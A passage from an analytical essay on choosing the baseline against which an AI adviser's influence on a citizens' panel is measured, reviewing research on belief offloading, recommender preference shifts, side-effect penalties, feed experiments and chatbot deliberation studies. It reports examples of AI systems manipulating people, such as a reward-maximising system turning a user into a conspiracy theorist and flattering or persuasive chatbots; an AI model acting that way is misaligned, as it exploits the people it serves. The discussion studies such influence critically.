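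The other difficulty was that the app, not the model, triggered each search. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas Digital Andy receives whatever passages the app sends. Smart, the lead author, concluded that Digital Andy is therefore not an extended system, though not all his co-authors agreed. By the same reasoning, an AI system that gives a panel member unrequested summaries would be a weaker candidate for part of her mind than one she chooses to consult. This can't be a strict test, since people also remember things without trying to.

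### Absorbed help and help on demand

One could draw a simpler, less metaphysical line between absorbed help, which a person received earlier and still carries with her, and help on demand, which she can call on while judging. A panel member's schooling and the book about animal suffering she read last year are absorbed help. Her phone would give her help on demand, and unlike the other two, it can be left outside the room.

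Clark and Chalmers rely on a similar contrast between influences in a person's distant past and things that are active in the present. Otto's notebook is active in the present because changing what is in it today changes where he walks today. Burning last year's book would not change what the panel member thinks about animals.

Drawing the line at help on demand is useful partly because organisers can enforce it. They can collect phones, but the dependence argument applies mostly to things nobody could collect, such as language. Help on demand can also respond to the question. If a participant is voting on AI systems, a chatbot in the room can find the argument most likely to move her, whereas a book about animals that she read a year ago was not written with that vote in mind. She has also had a year to test the book's claims against other things she has read.

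The distinction is not always sharp. A panel member's notes are available on demand, but if she wrote them herself, they may record only what she had already learned. *Hallucinating with AI* mentions theatre actors who used props, plot diagrams and bodily positions to remember an enormous number of parts. They had already learned the parts but still needed these aids to recall them. Similarly, a panel member without her notes may know more than she can recall.

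Timing is a harder problem. Suppose a member spends the weekend before the panel meets discussing its question with a chatbot, then arrives without her phone. She has absorbed the chatbot's help, but it was about the same question, and she has had two days to reflect on it rather than a year. Teng and colleagues found shifts in moral ratings that lasted well beyond two days.

### Beliefs that started with a chatbot

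*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using external resources to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether intentionally or not. The resources may be tools, other people or institutions, but the paper concentrates on AI.

The paper gives three conditions for offloading. In uptake, a person adopts a belief because of what an AI system told her or how it framed the issue. In formation, she reasons from the belief or acts on it. In integration, the belief lasts and continues to guide her in new situations. By then she holds it "independently" (the paper's quotation marks). The paper formally requires all three but also says that earlier stages may already qualify, so offloading is best treated as a matter of degree.

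In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who does. Months later, a friend points out that Aldi is cheaper and that most of their friends use it. Aldi would have suited his values better, but he never compared the two. If the chatbot had told him the prices and distances and left the choice to him, he would have handed over only the search. Guingrich and colleagues call this delegation and sum it up as "research this; I'll decide".

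In this example, absorbed help still differs from help on demand in when the person receives it. The newcomer no longer needs the chatbot to tell him where to shop. But absorbing a belief does not make it one's own in the sense people usually care about. If he joined a panel on supermarkets and left his phone outside, his judgment would still be influenced by the chatbot's suggestion.

A belief can still be a person's own if an AI system helped cause it. Guingrich and colleagues count a belief as dependent on AI if the system's output was a significant cause of it, even if the person feels he made up his own mind. By that test, most beliefs people acquire at school or in church depend on someone else. They reply that AI systems generate and frame claims the user would not have produced independently, while human testimony passes on a belief that someone holds. But teachers and newspaper columnists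 also choose what to emphasise, and few of their students or readers would have come up with the same arguments.

A better test of whether a belief is a person's own may be whether he can give reasons for it that he understands, and would give it up if those reasons turned out to be bad. A chatbot's user can pass if he has thought the matter through, but not by merely reciting the chatbot's reasons. Guingrich and colleagues leave open the minimum condition for owning a belief, and they ask whether some moral commitments could be offloaded at all.

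Even a belief that passes this test can cause trouble if the person who holds it has forgotten where it came from. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss source monitoring, which is how people remember and assess where their information came from. It allows someone to discount a claim when its source proves unreliable. If the parliament finds a fault in its AI adviser, members can stop consulting it at once, but they can't so easily discard a belief they formed with its help months ago if they no longer remember that it was involved.

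### "Use only your own judgment"

Suppose the organisers of the second panel give its members this instruction. The panel includes Otto with his notebook, the man who consults his chatbot about everything, and a woman who discussed the question with a chatbot at the weekend and has left her phone at home.

A strict follower of Clark and Chalmers would let Otto keep the notebook, because taking it away would be like damaging his memory. The same follower might have to let the man keep his phone too, unless she requires him to have already endorsed what it tells him. Adams and Aizawa would count both devices as outside help, as would Sterelny, but they could still accept Otto keeping his notebook, since the organisers could allow some assistance for fairness. None of these philosophers gives the organisers a reason to question whether the woman is unassisted, since her beliefs are all in her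 head. Guingrich and colleagues do, although she may have used the chatbot only to gather arguments and then decided for herself.

The organisers therefore can't decide what to allow by working out where the mind stops. They would do better to replace "your own judgment" with a rule that members can follow and staff can check, such as no use of AI systems from the day the invitations go out until the vote. Members could still keep their own notes, whichever view of Otto is correct. Staff could also ask members what they had discussed with AI systems before the invitations went out.

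This description of the condition would be enough for a comparator, though the invitation date is a compromise and the adviser's measured influence would leave out whatever members absorbed earlier. The panel's verdict doesn't gain authority as a standard just by being the members' own, because the credulous man could claim the same for his verdict.

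## Influence relative to what: the baseline as a counterfactual

A rule such as "no AI systems from the invitation to the vote" specifies how to run the second panel. The parliament wanted that panel so that it could learn how far the AI adviser moves people, which is the difference between what the first panel concluded and what it would have concluded without the adviser. Nobody can observe the latter, because people can't hear the question for the first time twice, so the parliament has to estimate it from a panel of similar people.

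A counterfactual is an alternative that didn't happen. "Otherwise" could refer to many counterfactuals, and researchers who study how AI systems change preferences have had to choose one.

### What would have happened anyway

AI developers usually train systems as if a person's preferences were fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They describe a person at each moment by a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she would rate the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Nobody can predict exactly how her state will change over time, so it has many possible paths, some more likely than others.

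Carroll and colleagues think that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" They answer it with the inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The paths that the person's state might then take, with their probabilities, are her natural evolution. A system influences her if it changes those probabilities:

P(path | what the system does) ≠ P(path | inaction)

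This definition covers accidental as well as deliberate influence. It also covers cases in which a person's opinion never changes. Suppose a panel member would have begun to doubt her first opinion after a few days, but a chatbot's reassurance prevented it. Polls before and after would find no change, yet the chatbot influenced her, because without it she would probably have changed her mind.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

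Under this definition, whether a system influences someone is a separate question from whether that influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state, in which he has become a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him a conspiracy theory, after which he is in the influenced state, or do nothing, after which he is in the natural state.

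Bob's ratings depend on his state. In his natural state, he gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him a theory. In his influenced state, he gives it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing him another theory.

Suppose the system's designers train it to collect as many points as possible, and Bob awards points at each step according to his state at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens when companies train recommender systems to maximise engagement over a long period. Over one step, doing nothing earns 10 points and showing a theory earns −100. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while showing a theory each time earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy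 theorist immediately and keeping him that way.

These totals add up points from Bob in two different states. If natural Bob judged all ten steps, constant conspiracy theories would score −1,000 and doing nothing would score 100. If influenced Bob judged them, the scores would be 1,000 and −1,000. Nothing the system could do would be best by both sets of ratings. To add the ratings, we have to assume that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

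It is much easier to tell whether the system influenced Bob. He would have stayed in his natural state if the system had done nothing, so it did influence him, and we can say so without deciding which version of Bob to believe.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while tired but is glad of once she has more energy. Many people would approve of this system more than of Bob's, although some would find it paternalistic. But a rule that considers only the numbers must treat the two systems alike.

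### Natural evolution as a standard

Natural evolution could be the standard in such cases, so that a system should do whatever the person would have wanted, at each moment, if the system had done nothing. This works well for Bob, who would never have wanted the theories. But Diana would stay on the sofa, because without the trainer she would have stayed tired and still not wanted nudges.

Carroll and colleagues criticize this standard because using it means giving up on AI systems helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed anyway. Such help is a large part of what people want from a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. MacAskill also wanted it from AI advisers in the long reflection, since he expected many of our present moral views to be wrong. Under this standard, a new moral argument would get credit only if people who had never heard it would have approved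 of its effects.

The standard doesn't even prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though being one wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps the ambition but never pursues it. A system that served his natural preferences would push him into poetry, and he would then hate being a poet.

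Designers could instead forbid the system from changing anyone's natural evolution at all. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the best behaviour the ban allows is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more permissive rule called unambiguous desirability. It allows a system to influence someone if the person, in every state they could end up in, would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Inaction here is a minimum the system must match, not a model of how people ought to develop. But Bob in his natural state and Diana when tired would both object to any influence, so the rule again permits only inaction. They suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system.

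Using inaction as a comparator only requires describing what people would have come to think without the system. Using it as a standard also requires that those views be worth following, which is plausible for Bob but doubtful for Diana.

### Finding a stand-in for inaction

In these examples, "do nothing" is one of the options. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what inaction means in practice, but they defend the concept as useful for theoretical analysis. Where inaction is especially hard to define, they recommend more caution about the system's influence.

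Inaction is hard to define for a feed that shows people either news or clickbait, because it has to show them something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Other social media researchers have compared recommender systems with a chronological feed, a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations as a substitute for their ideal baseline. Ideally, they would have compared each user with an "omniscient" version of herself, who could see and take in everything on the platform and had full control over how her preferences developed. This ideal is related to idealised reflection, in which philosophers ask what someone would conclude under specified better conditions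 for thinking. Because no omniscient users exist to supply data, the researchers asked how preferences would change if the recommender chose items at random, and called these changes natural preference shifts. Random recommendations are at least not chosen for their effect on the user.

But someone who sees a few random items is very different from someone who has seen everything. Random recommendations also depend on what the platform stocks. If most of its videos are about cars, a random feed will mostly show cars, and a user may well develop an interest in them. The researchers tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences shifted towards whatever they expected the feed to keep offering. So even the users' "natural" shifts were partly a response to the random feed.

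The simulated users' preferences lay on a circular scale and started close together. The researchers made users more predictable at certain points on the scale, which gave a recommender an incentive to move them there. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences to one spot. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards a different part of the scale.

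The researchers then trained a second recommender with a penalty for shifting users away from either their initial preferences or their natural preference shifts. They scored the items users chose under each recommender against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

| How the chosen items score | Without penalty | With penalty |
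|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement, measured by users' preferences at the time, by about 30%, but users ended up with items that they would also have liked had the recommender not changed their preferences. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the second recommender on all three with equal weight. This suggests that designers can train a system to stay close to a baseline once they have chosen one, at least in a simulation built so that a recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences. It does not show whether the baseline is a good one.

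### Changes that people welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind this penalty promising but its execution lacking. One of their objections concerns the random recommendations, but their main one would apply to any baseline. They argue that causal analysis "alone won't cut it" because people sometimes welcome the changes that a recommender causes.

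One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, because mushroom dishes seem worth enjoying. If a recipe app gradually led that author to like mushrooms, it would have influenced them by Carroll and colleagues' definition, and the author would have benefited.

Ashton and Franklin use the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about one's own preferences. If someone enjoys a kind of film but wishes she didn't, a recommender that keeps suggesting it acts against her meta-preference, even if she clicks every time. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Most are happy to change through learning or new experiences, but not through manipulation. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender that could predict an item's effect on a user should ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn people what a film contains.

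Whether influence counts as steering depends on preferences of this kind, so even a precise measure of influence does not determine how much of it is steering. An adviser that moved a panel by ten points might have used only arguments the members would endorse on inspection, or only tricks.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around their solution by changing people's meta-preferences first. Bob might come to be glad that he believes conspiracy theories. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but accept that an experience such as chronic illness can change them. Anyone who wants to respect a person's meta-preferences must decide whether to ask about them before or after the influence, and so needs a baseline for meta-preferences too. Carroll and colleagues mention a heuristic from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that requires the person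 to agree, both before and after a nudge, that it is beneficial. Bob's case fails this test because he would have objected beforehand. The test is harder to apply to someone who has consulted the same adviser every day for years, because it may be too late to ask what she would have thought before.

### When the comparison begins

"Without the adviser" could mean that the adviser never existed, that it stopped giving advice this morning, or that it did not make its last remark. Researchers trying to stop AI systems from causing unnecessary damage have faced a similar choice.

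For Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a typical problem was a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room because nobody told it to care about vases. They reduce the system's reward according to how far it has changed things from a baseline:

total reward = reward for the task − β × distance from the baseline

β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Designers must choose both the baseline and the measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the two in simple simulated worlds.

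Their first baseline was the state of things when the system began. They tried it in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three distance measures, the system took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating is an irreversible change. For a panel, the equivalent is to poll the members before they meet and attribute every later change of mind to the adviser. An adviser penalized for those changes would have a reason to stop members from learning anything, even from witnesses.

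Their second baseline was inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the system had done nothing from the start. This solved the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But in another world, the system earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under most versions of the penalty, the system then put the vase back to be broken, because an intact vase would have been a difference from the baseline.

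A panel that never had the adviser is an inaction baseline, which works well for measuring influence but would work badly as a target for the adviser to match. For example, if the adviser corrected a panel member's false belief about how AI systems work and this changed her vote, a penalty for every vote that differed from those of the panel without the adviser would give the adviser a reason to persuade her of the false belief again.

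The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the system had done nothing in place of its latest action, given everything it had done before. The system is penalised for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing it. With this baseline, the system avoided the bad behaviour in both the sushi and vase worlds under every penalty.

This baseline is easy to misread when applied to an adviser, though. Suppose an adviser makes forty remarks, and each one makes a member a quarter of a point more favourable to legal protection. A researcher who compares the member only with how she would be without the last remark will find an effect of a quarter of a point, although the adviser has moved her by ten points. To find the full effect, the researcher would have to add up all forty comparisons. Christiano's imagined attacker, who picks each message from several that a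 human might plausibly send, would look harmless for the same reason.

Krakovna and colleagues also had to allow for delayed effects. If a system puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. So they compare the futures that would follow from acting and from not acting. Advice can also have delayed effects, as when a member remembers a remark the following week and changes her mind because of it.

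They leave another problem unsolved. If a system is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would mean a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is trivial compared with a crash, so the system would not be penalized for it. Similarly, if a panel had relied on its adviser for so long that it could not deliberate alone, almost anything the adviser did would seem harmless compared with the confusion its silence would cause. The parliament therefore has a better baseline if its citizens also keep up their skills as a fallback.

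### Feeds without the algorithm

The largest experiments on these questions come from social media. Twitter originally showed people posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a feed that used machine learning to choose and order posts for each user, but it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) uses this group as its baseline.

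Huszár and colleagues counted how many people in each group saw posts by a given party's elected politicians. An amplification of 0% means the posts were equally likely to reach people on both feeds, and 100% means the personalised feed doubled their reach. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. In Canada, it was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries studied, the personalised feed amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. For individual politicians, however, there was no significant link between party and amplification.

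A feed in time order is a sensible comparator because it is simple and people had used it before. But it isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and its content depends almost entirely on whom the user follows. The amplification figures therefore measure how the personalised feed differs from this one alternative. If the baseline were no platform at all, the ratio would involve dividing by zero, because people who don't use Twitter see none of these posts there.

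The control group was also indirectly exposed to the algorithm, because its members could see posts that people with personalised feeds had passed on. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the groups more alike and so to understate the algorithm's effect. The second panel has the same problem if its members talk to friends who use the adviser.

These results are about what people saw, not what they came to believe. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the beliefs of people using X (formerly Twitter). They ran two experiments at once, switching some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. The study involved 4,965 active users in the United States in 2023, according to Scimex's news summary of the paper, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

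Participants kept to their assigned feeds for seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, reports that switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. For example, people who switched to it became more likely to prioritise Republican policy issues than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no effect on political attitudes.

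The algorithm's measured influence therefore depends on which feed participants start with. Someone who ran only the second experiment might conclude that the algorithm has no political influence, when it may already have had its effect. As evidence, the researchers found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that switching to the chronological feed did little to change whom people followed. Since the chronological feed shows posts from accounts people follow, it would still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence.

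Nobody had randomly assigned people to their feeds before the experiment, so the people on the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for reasons other than the feed.

If the persistence is real, AI systems that citizens used before the invitations went out might have influenced them more than the adviser does, and comparing the parliament's two panels would not show this. To measure that earlier influence, the parliament would need people who had never used such systems, and they would probably be unusual in other ways.

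### Two advisers and three baselines

Suppose the parliament runs the experiment with several large, similar panels on legal protection for AI systems. All the figures here are invented. Among people polled without preparation, 40% support protection. After a briefing by human experts and a group discussion, 52% do. On a panel that can also search the web, support is 54%. On a panel that has all of this and an AI adviser, it is 60%.

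The adviser's influence is 20 points if the baseline is the cold poll, 8 if it is the briefing and discussion, and 6 if it is the panel with web search. The parliament then tries a second adviser with another panel that has the same briefing, discussion and web search, and support is 47%.

| Baseline | Support for protection | Influence of first adviser (60%) | Influence of second adviser (47%) |
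|---|---|---|---|
| Cold poll | 40% | +20 | +7 |
| Briefing and discussion | 52% | +8 | −5 |
| Briefing, discussion and web search | 54% | +6 | −7 |

With the second adviser, the choice of baseline changes the direction of the influence as well as its size. Using different baselines, a campaigner against protection could correctly calculate that this adviser pushed citizens 7 points towards protection, and a campaigner for protection that it pushed them 7 points away, and each could complain about the result.

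Only the bottom row isolates the effect of the advisers. The first adviser's 20 points over the cold poll include 12 that came with the briefing and discussion and 2 that came with web search. But the other rows might also be useful to the parliament. If it would otherwise commission an ordinary opinion poll, the 20 points measure how much the whole procedure would change the result. If it has always used panels without computers, it might want to know the combined effect of adding web search and an adviser. Reporting any one of these figures as *the* influence of the adviser would be misleading.

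Even the 6 points in the bottom row measure the first adviser's effect only on people who had this briefing, this discussion and this kind of web search. Without web search, the adviser might have moved people further, since those who can search might find some of its arguments for themselves. Or it might have moved them less, if they believed its claims only after checking them online.

Percentages can also hide influence. Suppose a third adviser also left support at 54%, but persuaded a tenth of the panel to change from no to yes and another tenth to change from yes to no. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, it influenced many people, but the parliament would see no difference between the totals. Researchers could detect this influence by comparing how individuals' answers change on each panel, and by asking members for their reasons and how sure they are.

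The parliament could use the bottom row because web search is a normal part of life. If that were its only reason, it might be showing status quo bias, which means preferring a state of affairs because it already exists. It would have a better reason if it were deciding whether to give advisers to panels that already had web search, since the bottom row compares those two options.

"Unassisted by this adviser" therefore describes at least three of the conditions in this example, each of which leads to a different answer. To pick out one, the organisers must list everything they leave in place, including who wrote the briefing and what AI the witnesses and the search engine may use. Another researcher could then set up the same condition and check the result.

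## What researchers have used as the unaided condition

Researchers tested AI support in Sweden's breast screening programme against the usual practice of having two people read each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that readers found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women under the usual practice and 6.4 with AI support. The comparison was sensible because the programme had to choose between the two. But the two readers could catch each other's misses, so the trial could not show how well one person reads scans alone.

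Other experimenters have compared AI users with people who had a search engine, the open internet, no tools at all, or a chatbot that would discuss only travel. None of these groups had AI help with the question at hand, but the choice of group can determine whether an AI system looks very useful or useless.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens to rate a set of policy proposals. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the proposals in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards the participants rate the proposals again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026).

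Like a deliberative poll, the parliament's second panel uses no AI but gives people a great deal of human help. Fishkin was more interested in the second set of ratings than the first because he wanted to know what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

It is unclear which part of this help changes people's minds. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. This was only one jury, but if other panels behave the same way, organisers who want an AI-free panel should worry at least as much about who or what helped write the briefing pack as about chatbots in the discussion room.

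### Using the polls to judge chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on which policies are right. They proposed that a chatbot's influence on someone's views should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same question.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Some proposals were about public policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and others were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether designers should make them as human-like as possible. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

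Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed the topic. They sent the model between two and ten messages, and the average conversation took ten minutes. The model's only special instruction was not to reveal its name or maker.

The remaining quarter, the control group, discussed travel with the same chatbots. Half of the topics were about chatbots, and someone might change her mind about human-like chatbots just by talking to one. The travel group also talked to a chatbot and rated the proposals twice, so the difference between the groups should come from discussing the topic. This comparison can't show whether a chatbot changes minds more than a newspaper article or a friend would, because nobody in the travel group received information about the proposals.

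About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting movement in either direction. Across proposals, the average shift after chatting tended to go the same way as in the earlier poll, a statistically significant association for both the policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01).

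Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of such an association in the travel group and concluded that it came from discussing the topic. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect.

Hewitt and colleagues use two reference conditions. The travel group shows how far the chatbots moved people, and the deliberative polls are the standard for judging whether that movement was desirable. They defend using the polls by arguing that participants learn relevant facts, hear from people who disagree, and change their minds mainly because they recognise good reasons. This argument does not require the polls to be free of AI.

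### The same average, a different spread

One important difference was that participants' ratings moved closer together after the original polls but further apart after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of the ratings fell by 0.13 after the polls. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03).

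Two groups can have the same average shift even if opinions converge in one and diverge in the other. Suppose one person rates a proposal 3 and another rates it 7. A deliberative poll might move the first person to 5 and leave the second at 7, while a chatbot might leave the first at 3 and move the second to 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the gap between the two people shrinks from 4 to 2 after the poll and grows from 4 to 6 after the chatbot.

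Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than opponents in a discussion group would, though they did not test this. The evidence that the chatbots increased the spread is weaker than the evidence that they failed to reduce it. The spread of ratings rose significantly from before the chats to after them, but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07).

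Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their standard. Experts must choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and the researchers say nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere". All the participants were American, and the method can only cover questions that have been polled recently. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because too much had changed since the last poll on it. They also accept that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, so they do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

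Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also warn that similar shifts in opinion do not show that people reasoned in similar ways. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an article for general readers, they give the example of a model that moves people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments. A model that quoted invented figures in favour of a sensible energy policy would do well by this measure. They also have to assume that a different random sample of the public would have changed its mind in roughly the same way, which is a large assumption when the standard rests on a single poll per topic.

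### No tools at all

The strictest control allows no tools. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays while sensors recorded the electrical activity of their brains. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and a "Brain-only" group used no tools. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, most participants were students, they had 20 minutes for each essay, and the search engine group saw no AI-generated answers.

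Connections between brain regions were strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. People who had used ChatGPT also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) question much of this. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants and point out that weaker connections may mean only that people paid attention to different things or were less motivated. The three-group design does help interpret one result, though. ChatGPT users were worse at quoting their essays, but the search group did as well as people who had no tools, so the difficulty does not seem to come from outside help in general. A less alarming explanation is that people remember sentences better if they wrote them.

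If Kosmyna and colleagues had compared ChatGPT only with no tools, they could not have separated the effects of AI from those of having any source to consult. But that comparison shows the whole difference between writing with a chatbot and writing with only what one already knows. The no-tools group is about as close as experiments with adults come to purely unassisted judgment, even though these students had many years of schooling.

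### A search engine

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also compared three conditions. They ran two nationally representative survey experiments, on American crime rates and on vaccine safety, and assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no assistance. The chatbot users learned more than people with no assistance, but on most measures they did no better than the Google users. The exception was that they better understood the material they had researched.

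The right control depends on what people would do without a chatbot, which varies from person to person. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that chatbots now handle requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites or human helpers, or would not have been made. For someone who would not have looked anything up, the realistic control is no assistance.

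Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues used several baselines in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study of voters in the United Kingdom. They asked 1,147 people how far they believed true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine without AI features, and rated all the statements again.

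Each person left two topics unresearched, and these served as the baseline without research. People believed true statements more and false ones less on the topics they did research, a benefit of 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The other baseline was the search engine. Chatbot users differed from search engine users by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13), but they finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

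The paper's title overstates how equal the two methods were. The researchers decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, but their interval extends beyond that range. Chatbots might have an advantage as large as half the average benefit from research, or search engines might have a smaller advantage. The result does make a large difference unlikely, at least over a session this short.

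The same researchers ran another experiment in which all 1,711 participants used a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to persuade or flatter the user, and the control was the same model without these instructions. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people believed. Researchers can use this control to test whether an adviser's instructions matter, but not to measure the effect of having an adviser rather than none.

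Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that their search engine was already somewhat dated, since most search engines now show AI summaries above the results. Researchers repeating the experiment today must either turn the summaries off and test a tool few people still use, or leave them on and compare one kind of AI with another.

Two studies with the same control can produce different results because they measure different things. The magazine 5enses (2026) describes a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which some of 4,500 participants researched a question with a chatbot and others with Google Search. The chatbot users had shallower knowledge afterwards and, for example, gave worse advice on starting a vegetable garden. People may recognise true statements equally well after either kind of research but differ in how well they can explain a subject to others.

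Researchers can also give the control group similar information in a simpler form. *In pursuit of informed voters* reports three experiments on websites that help voters compare their opinions with those of political parties. Two compared a website that had a chatbot with one that offered no extra information. The third compared the chatbot with explanations that voters could click on, so only that experiment can show whether a conversation adds anything to written text.

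### The open internet

The most carefully enforced control in these studies comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners learn dangerous laboratory skills. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Half of them, the control group, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

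The internet group had search engines, databases, textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them, so participants had nobody to ask for help.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the main sequence of tasks. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

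The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the AI models dated from mid-2025. Because of its control condition, the trial also measured only what AI adds for someone who has the internet but cannot ask another person, though most learners can. If a knowledgeable friend could have answered the same questions, blocking messages made AI look more useful than it would be in ordinary life.

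Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The control group therefore had useful help, and AI would probably have looked much better if that group had had no internet at all.

The trial also shows how far organisers can enforce a rule against AI. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The parliament's panel should expect more exposure to AI than this, because its members will be unsupervised in the evenings and will come across AI-written text in everyday life whatever the rules are.

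### People who never had AI and people who lost it

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in how to use AI before dividing them into groups, so the internet group had learned to use a tool and then had to work without it. Between the second week and the eighth, that group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping.

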